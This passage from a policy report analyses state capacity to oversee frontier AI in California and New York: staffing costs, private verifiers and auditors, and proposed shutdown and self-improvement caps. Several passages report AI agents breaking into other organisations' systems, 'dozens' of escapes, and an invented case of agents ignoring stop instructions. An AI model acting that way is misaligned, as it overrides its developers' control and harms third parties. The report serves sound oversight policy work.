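Pay is an obstacle. California's budget allows about $309,000 a year for each SB 53 post at Cal OES, to cover salary, pension, health insurance, equipment and overheads. In 2025, leading AI companies commonly advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares. Even if Cal OES spent its whole allowance on salary, it would reach only the lower end of that market. The gap is presumably narrower for policy analysts and compliance lawyers, which may be one reason the known hires have such backgrounds.

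Hiring also takes time. The money for Cal OES's posts arrived 275 days after Newsom signed SB 53, and New York took about six months to announce its first full-time employee. If specialists stayed for two years and each replacement took six months to find, each post would be empty 20% of the time, and a team of two would be short at least one person 36% of the time. The middle workload estimate for Cal OES is already more than one person can handle.

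More people are training for this work than a few years ago. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, had a record 74 participants in its three-month fellowship in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. People leaving its programmes have gone to organisations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Public bodies can evidently attract some of them, but a state office has to compete for them with national institutions as well as companies.

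### Where the Carnegie report's contributors went

The author notes in the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give a small sample of where independent experts go. The report has 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it appeared in November 2026, six of these 18 people had changed jobs:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a writer, had gone to Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, an adviser, had gone to OpenAI.
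- Chen had gone to Cal OES.
- Two writers had gone to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.
- Marta Ziosi had gone to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

Two of the 18 (11%) had joined companies that SB 53 covers, and one had joined the state. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and most of the 18 hadn't moved. Cuéllar's move still matters because he co-led the expert group whose 2025 report gave California its "trust but verify" approach, and he now works for one of the companies the state has to check.

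A move like this leaves the state with one fewer expert it could ask to judge a company without a conflict of interest. It doesn't mean that the person's earlier advice was biased, and companies need employees who understand the law. Companies can also hire away state officials. California's general ethics rules bar many former officials from lobbying their old agency for pay for a year, and officials can't take part in decisions about a company while negotiating a job there. But the rules don't stop an official who has read a company's confidential summaries from joining a competitor.

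### Recognising private verifiers

Governor Newsom of California signed two laws on private AI experts on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organizations, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who check whether a company's internal controls meet state law. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the verification organizations as having "sufficient technical expertise to objectively review AI models".

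The enacted text of the first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job of recognising verifiers to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the Department of Technology. The process would work like this:

1. GovOps consults working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.
2. By 1 January 2028 it develops and publishes application requirements, the criteria for recognition and procedures for withdrawing it.
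3. A would-be verifier submits its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let GovOps check its claims.
4. GovOps decides whether to recognise it.
5. At least 12 months later, the verifier begins sending GovOps and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance.

The 2028 deadline applies to the rules, so GovOps could meet it without recognising anyone. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) said he had ordered agencies to fast-track both laws but gave no new dates.

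SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire a verifier. An early version gave them a strong reason to, because courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a history of the bill's versions, shows that legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

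Legislators also dropped a state commission that would have set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to do this for every industry, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The objection was reasonable because the commission would have covered AI in hospitals, banks and power stations. Cal OES has a narrower task, but it has only two people for it.

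### Registering auditors

AB 1405 goes further than SB 813 by prohibiting anyone from offering, selling or carrying out an audit of this kind without registering, starting on 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the full text.

| | SB 813: verifiers | AB 1405: auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Test for entry | GovOps judges expertise | None; the auditor supplies information and pays a fee |
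| Must they join? | No | Yes, to sell audits of compliance with state law |
| Who pays them | Usually the company under assessment, at market rates | Usually the company under assessment |
| What the state receives | A yearly report on methods | Registration details, and complaints from the public |
| Sanction | Loss of recognition | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |

The law requires the members of an auditing team to collectively have the necessary expertise, but GovOps has no duty to check this before it issues a registration number, so registration does not prove that a team has that expertise.

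The independence rules are more detailed. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest in the client that would impair their judgement, and they may not audit their own work. Nobody who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months may join the audit team. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have extended that last ban for 12 months afterwards, but the final text lets auditors take a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

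The law also gives GovOps explicit power to obtain information when it investigates a complaint against an auditor. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such power over the companies that build the models.

Neither law requires audit findings to be sent to the state. The auditor gives the client a report that lists each deficiency and describes whether the client followed its own safety standards, then keeps the supporting records for ten years. An Attorney General would need almost exactly this information to prove that a company broke its framework. Because a prosecutor could try to subpoena the report, company lawyers may advise against commissioning an audit that no law requires.

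A requirement may come later. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028, a year before California's register has to open, so the first auditors of frontier developers may start work before California has any rules for them. AB 1405 probably won't cover the Illinois audits, since its reference to "state law" most naturally means California law.

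### Overseeing the overseers

GovOps told legislators that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is eight to 16 times Cal OES's annual budget for SB 53. At Cal OES's cost per post, it would pay for 16 to 32 people, although some of the money would go toward building an online system.

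GovOps based its cost estimate on a version of the bill that differs from the final law, so the estimate may no longer hold. If it does hold, fees are unlikely to cover the cost, because fifty registered auditors would each have to pay $100,000 to $200,000. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit that specialises in testing models might not. Legislators would probably have to add general tax revenue.

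Accounting firms have another advantage. The California Board of Accountancy had warned about overlapping regulators, and the final law lets licensed accountants meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If a complaint against an accountant holds up, GovOps refers it to the board, which investigates. This saves GovOps some work, but a board that regulates accountants may struggle to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was done well.

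### Will paid verifiers be lenient?

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argues that expert private bodies can update their standards faster than a regulator can. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom's comparison of these bodies with the private board that sets American accounting standards and with LEED, the certification scheme for green buildings. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also presented it as a substitute for federal action, arguing in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the federal government was unable or unwilling to assess AI safety risks.

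In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations objected that the system was premature because the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with neither agreed standards nor enough resources for complex audits. Assembly staff concluded instead that if nobody knows who may audit or by what standard, the state has to settle those questions before it can require audits. The staff's argument is more persuasive, because a profession rarely develops standards for a service that nobody is required to buy.

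The more serious worry is that a verifier that depends on a company for income will judge it too leniently. SB 813 bars payment that depends on the result, but a verifier can still lose the next contract by being strict. With only about six large frontier developers, a specialist firm that worked equally for all of them would get about 17% of its income from each. The law sets no limit on how much a verifier may earn from one client, though GovOps could write one into its criteria.

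The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much was due to payment alone. Leniency is also harder to catch in an AI audit, which involves more judgement than a reading from a chimney.

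Pooled payment could also work for AI. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed it to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. New York is closest to having a pool because DFS already charges large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act. If DIGIT counted outside experts as part of that cost, large developers would pay for the review without choosing the reviewer.

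Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR can be dependent, since it has some reason to be tactful if it hopes to be invited back.

### Borrowing from other institutions

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. A state can freely use the methods and results that CAISI publishes. It would normally need the company's consent to see anything else, and the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation of frontier AI, has little reason to press companies for that consent. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license verifiers and receive audit results twice a year. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the draft, which doesn't mention states, CAISI could refer problems to the Attorney General and other federal agencies.

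The UK AI Security Institute is a better source of methods. It publishes many of its evaluations and gives away Inspect, its software for running them. It relies on companies' trust to get its unpublished results, so it presumably can't share them with California without permission. It was also the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations, but it could save a new official weeks of background reading.

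The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, reads some of the same documents as the states, including OpenAI's framework. The Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether a US state could sign one.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, for SB 53 (2026-27) | 2 posts | $618,000 |
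| California Department of Justice, for SB 53 (2026-27) | 8 posts | $2.2 million |
| DIGIT (2026-27) | Not published | $10.4 million |
| UK AI Security Institute (its own figures, 2025) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million |
| EU AI Office (European Commission's figure, 2025) | More than 125 | Part of the Commission's budget |

The UK institute's budget is well over 100 times what Cal OES has for SB 53. The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because the institute builds tests and runs them on models while Cal OES mainly reads documents. But the institute's budget gives an idea of what a government has to spend to test frontier models itself.

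Universities can provide experts as well as publications. CCST places scientists in Cal OES, and four outside experts advised GovOps on its November report about strengthening the state's AI laws. They were professors Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford, and Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer. They finished within about two months of the governor's order, so California can get good policy advice quickly. All four are known mainly for work on governance and technology policy, so an official would need other experts to help interpret an alarming biology result.

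### The choice for a small office

Unlike contractors or friendly institutions, employees clearly count as the "personnel" who may see confidential documents under SB 53.

Hiring outside experts gives an agency more depth for a short time. METR's work at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours. At Cal OES's staffing cost of about $172 an hour, a project of that size would cost $189,000, or 31% of the agency's annual SB 53 budget. Doing the same at six companies would cost $1.1 million, nearly twice that budget but 11% of DIGIT's. Private firms would probably charge more. Each company would still have to agree to let the experts in, because hiring METR wouldn't give Cal OES any new right to see Anthropic's data.

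Help from another institution costs a state agency little, but that institution sets the priorities. The UK institute will test the models that matter to the British government, on its own timetable, and it has no reason to answer a question about one sentence in a confidential summary sent to California officials.

Cal OES would probably do best to fill two posts with generalists who can judge a safety argument and know which specialist to ask. A full-time biologist would have too little to do. If each of 24 internal-use summaries a year needed four hours of a biologist's time, that would be 96 hours, or about 5% of one post. A university scientist could cover this with a day's work each month. The agency would have to appoint that scientist to a formal part-time role before the first worrying summary arrived, because a legal dispute over the word "personnel" could otherwise delay the review.

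DIGIT has enough money to employ two or three people who have run model evaluations themselves. They could check contractors' work, which is hard for an office with no evaluators. DIGIT's next few job advertisements will be a better indication than its budget of whether it will hire them.

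## Proposed new duties: safety standards and emergency shutdown

California's governor proposed this autumn that state officials set safety standards, order companies to shut down dangerous models and possibly limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. This work would be much harder than reading documents, because it would require technical skills that the agencies are already short of and officials would have only hours to make some decisions.

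### The September order

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The order from the Governor of California gives the work to GovOps and sets three deadlines:

- By 16 November 2026, after consulting Cal OES and national experts, GovOps had to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.
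- By 1 May 2027 it must publish its criteria for recognising private verifiers under SB 813, eight months before the law requires them.
- By 1 December 2027 it must start on what appears to be the auditor register under AB 1405, 13 months early.

Newsom asked GovOps to assess four ideas by the November deadline. Large developers would have verifiers working on site. Verifiers would check companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Frontier models would have a "kill switch", which a verifier would test regularly. Companies would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kinds seen in 2026.

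The order doesn't itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) traces the idea to the vetoed bill SB 1047. Newsom asked whether the four ideas were technically feasible and likely to work, but not how many people the state would need to run them. The order provides no money or staff.

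### The November report

GovOps' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than the order in three ways. The order had suggested that private verifiers would decide which standards were adequate, but the California Governor's announcement gives that job to the state. The order had raised the possibility of a shutdown switch that companies would build, and under the proposal the state could also order a company to use it. The proposal also adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

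| Proposed duty | What officials would need to know | Time to decide | Closest task today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set baseline standards | How much danger is acceptable, and which tests reveal it | Months, then regular revision | Advising on who the law covers |
| Oversee independent testing at every stage | Whether a test was good enough, and what to do about a bad result | Days, if a model is still in training | Reading transparency reports after release |
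| Receive more kinds of incident report | Which reports are serious | Hours | Reviewing a narrow list of incidents |
| Order a shutdown | Which model is responsible, who controls it and what depends on it | Hours | None |
| Cap self-improvement | How much AI is speeding up a company's research | Weeks, repeated as models improve | Reading internal-use summaries |

To write a standard, officials would have to decide how much danger is acceptable and defend that decision against companies that know the technology better.

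The standards would also cover more companies, since Newsom wants them to apply to all AI companies. According to his September order, California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. If checking one company against the standards took the 137 hours estimated earlier for frameworks and transparency reports, checking 32 would take about 4,400 hours a year, or more than two full-time staff. The California Legislature had already written in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

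Private verifiers would do most of the testing. Two verifiers at each of six large developers would make 12 people, more than the ten posts California funds for SB 53. But the state would have to decide what to do if a verifier found a dangerous capability halfway through training. The company would want to continue, because its computers cost money even when idle, and the verifier would have no authority to stop it.

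Wider incident reporting is the closest of the five duties to work Cal OES already does. The governor's announcement refers to "dozens" of recent escapes. Three dozen reports at 40 hours each would take 1,440 hours, nearly all the spare time in the middle estimate for Cal OES's two posts. Sorting the reports first would reduce this a good deal.

The cap would be the hardest to administer because there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. If the state set a cap at twice the earlier pace, Anthropic could defend an estimate below the cap while the state defended one above it. Under the announcement's definition, a company that kept one researcher in the process could claim that its models never worked "without human input", however little that researcher did.

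The report also calls for transparency about companies' use of AI in AI research. Such transparency would be much easier to introduce, and it would fill a gap, since internal-use summaries don't have to cover the subject.

### A shutdown order, hour by hour

Suppose that by 2028 legislators have given the director of Cal OES the power to order a shutdown. The case below is invented.

| Saturday | Who calls whom | What officials know |
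|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A water company calls the state's warning centre | Someone is changing the chemical doses at a treatment plant, and operators have switched to manual control |
| 02:50 | The warning centre wakes a Cal-CSIC analyst | Two more water companies report the same problem |
| 04:00 | The analyst calls a cloud computing company | The commands come from servers it rents out |
| 05:15 | The cloud company calls back | An AI developer rents the servers |
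| 05:30 | The analyst calls the developer | An engineer confirms that agents running an unreleased model are active there and have ignored an instruction to stop |
| 06:00 | The analyst calls the director, a state lawyer and the FBI | One model is probably responsible, but copies may be running elsewhere |
| 06:30 | The director orders the developer to stop the model | |
| 07:15 | The developer calls to confirm that it has done so | Only the water companies can tell whether the commands have ended |

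The shutdown order comes four hours and 20 minutes after the first call, and officials spend more than three-quarters of that time finding out whose model it is. This timeline is optimistic, since OpenAI took ten days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Until then, a shutdown power would have been useless because the state wouldn't have known whom to order. A list of emergency contacts at each developer would help with the calls, but California has no register of developers, and faster detection by the companies would help more.

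The director in this case acts on one engineer's account. Waiting for the logs might take a day, and the state might not employ a specialist who could read them. The director can reduce the risk of a mistake by choosing a narrow order. Stopping an unreleased model delays the developer's research slightly without affecting customers. If the agents had been running a released model, the director could first have ordered the developer to suspend one customer's account.

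The worst mistake would be to order a widely used model withdrawn from everyone when the model was not the cause of the problem. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would lose about $27 million for each day it could sell nothing, or 44 times what Cal OES receives in a year for SB 53. Its customers would probably lose more. If they lost three times as much, a one-day order would cost the company and its customers about $110 million in total.

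A shutdown order is worth its cost if the harm multiplied by the chance that the order prevents it exceeds that cost. If the harm would be $1 billion, the threshold in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a one-day order needs an 11% chance of preventing it and a three-day order needs 33%. If the harm would be $10 billion, a one-day order needs only about 1%. Officials could therefore justify a short order on quite weak evidence, but they would need much better evidence to extend it. A sensible statute would make the first order expire after a day unless a judge renewed it.

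This sum leaves out the harm a shutdown can cause. Switching off a model without warning may be dangerous if it runs machinery or helps a hospital's security staff. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A shutdown order can also fail. Rebuilding a server didn't keep OpenAI's agents off the internet in July, and a developer can't be ordered to recall a model that others have already copied.

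California has some experience with costly precautionary shutdowns. In October 2019 the utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customers because it feared high winds would bring down its lines and start fires. PG&E could measure wind and humidity against thresholds its engineers had set in advance, but officials have nothing comparable for AI agents.

A developer that receives a call at 05:30 would usually stop the model itself, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the model behind the Hugging Face attack. The power to order a shutdown matters when the company refuses, most likely because it disputes the evidence. The official would then most need someone who could judge whether the company was right.

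### Who would act, and who would pay

Newsom's announcement assigns the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an agency to exercise it, and includes no budget or staffing for any of the new duties. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the full report contains detailed guidance on shutdown authority, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bullock also called the cap on recursive self-improvement a ban, but the announcement describes a power to impose a cap, which the state might never use.

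The Legislative Analyst's Office analysed a rival plan, a proposed ballot measure that was more definite about who would respond to emergencies. It would have created a commission to issue emergency orders, certify evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a model's capabilities. Companies would have funded the commission through registration fees and yearly charges, and some violations could have cost them 20% of their California revenue.

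California would need legislation for almost all of the new duties, because a governor can direct state agencies by executive order but can't usually impose new obligations on private companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers. The Emergency Services Act, for example, lets a governor issue orders with the force of law during a proclaimed emergency, and its list of causes includes cyberterrorism. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a public nuisance. Neither route would be quick or certain against a company that objected, and neither could set permanent standards.

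New York's plans are at an earlier stage. According to Spangler, Governor Hochul said on 21 September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch, although the summary attached to his article has "require" instead of "investigate". The RAISE Act lets DIGIT write rules about reporting, so a shutdown requirement would probably need a new statute. DIGIT can recommend changes to the act in its yearly report, but the first report is not due until January 2028.

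A bill in Congress by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or fully shut down a model. This requirement would be easier to administer than the power Newsom proposes, because officials would not have to decide when to use that ability.

### Powers first or capacity first

The case for acting now rests on the risk of waiting, which is one side of the evidence dilemma behind SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, and the events of 2026 have strengthened that warning. A state that spent two years recruiting specialists before creating the new duties could face an emergency without the authority to respond, even if its staff were good.

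Legislators also tend to fund agencies to carry out new duties rather than to build expertise in advance. The 2025 bill to create an AI team in the Department of Justice, which would have had expertise but few new tasks, stalled in committee, while SB 53 brought the department eight positions. An agency that waits for experts before it accepts new powers may end up without the experts or the powers.

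Rob Reich, who advised on the November report, complained that there is "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches" at an AI developer than of its models. The comparison is fair, but a county health inspector can close a kitchen because the county has a detailed food code and inspectors who have seen many kitchens, and the state lacks a comparable code and experienced inspectors for AI models.

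California's experience with SB 53 is one argument against giving state agencies a shutdown power. Cal OES was still writing its procedures for extreme AI events in August, although its duties were mainly to receive and review reports. If SB 53 had also given it a shutdown power, the agency would probably have had nobody ready to use it. An unused power can be worse than none, because if the state doesn't act, companies and the public may assume it has judged a model safe.

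Mandatory testing could create false assurance in the same way. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers' growing reliance on evaluators who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. If verifiers are lenient and no state employee can judge their work, people may trust a certificate more than the underlying test justifies.

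These objections apply more strongly to some duties than to others. Officials could take on wider incident reporting soon, and could require companies to build and rehearse a shutdown, because the companies would do most of the work. The power to order a shutdown could also reasonably come early if the law named the official who holds it, funded a specialist on call at all hours and made each order expire quickly. States should delay the cap until someone can measure what it would limit.

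Legislators seem to want more than the easy parts of these proposals. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that they questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. Several industry leaders had endorsed a slowdown in AI development in September, according to Kuang, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company with those views could still fight an order to shut down its own model. Newsroom America quotes only supporters of the November report, and the objections will probably become clearer once there is a bill.

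Much of this now depends on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January 2027. He has promised to move quickly on legislation and said that trust in AI comes from "verification, not pinky promises". He called the panel's work a starting point, so he hasn't committed to every item. His campaign promised on its *Artificial Intelligence* page to set firm limits on AI that operates beyond human oversight, with industry consulted but not in control.

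If he and legislators followed SB 53's timetable, a bill signed in autumn 2027 would take effect in January 2028 and its funding would arrive that July. Before then, his first budget proposal, due by 10 January, will show whether he intends to fund the work Newsom has already ordered. Even if he does, the money would normally arrive on 1 July, two months after GovOps must publish its criteria for verifiers.
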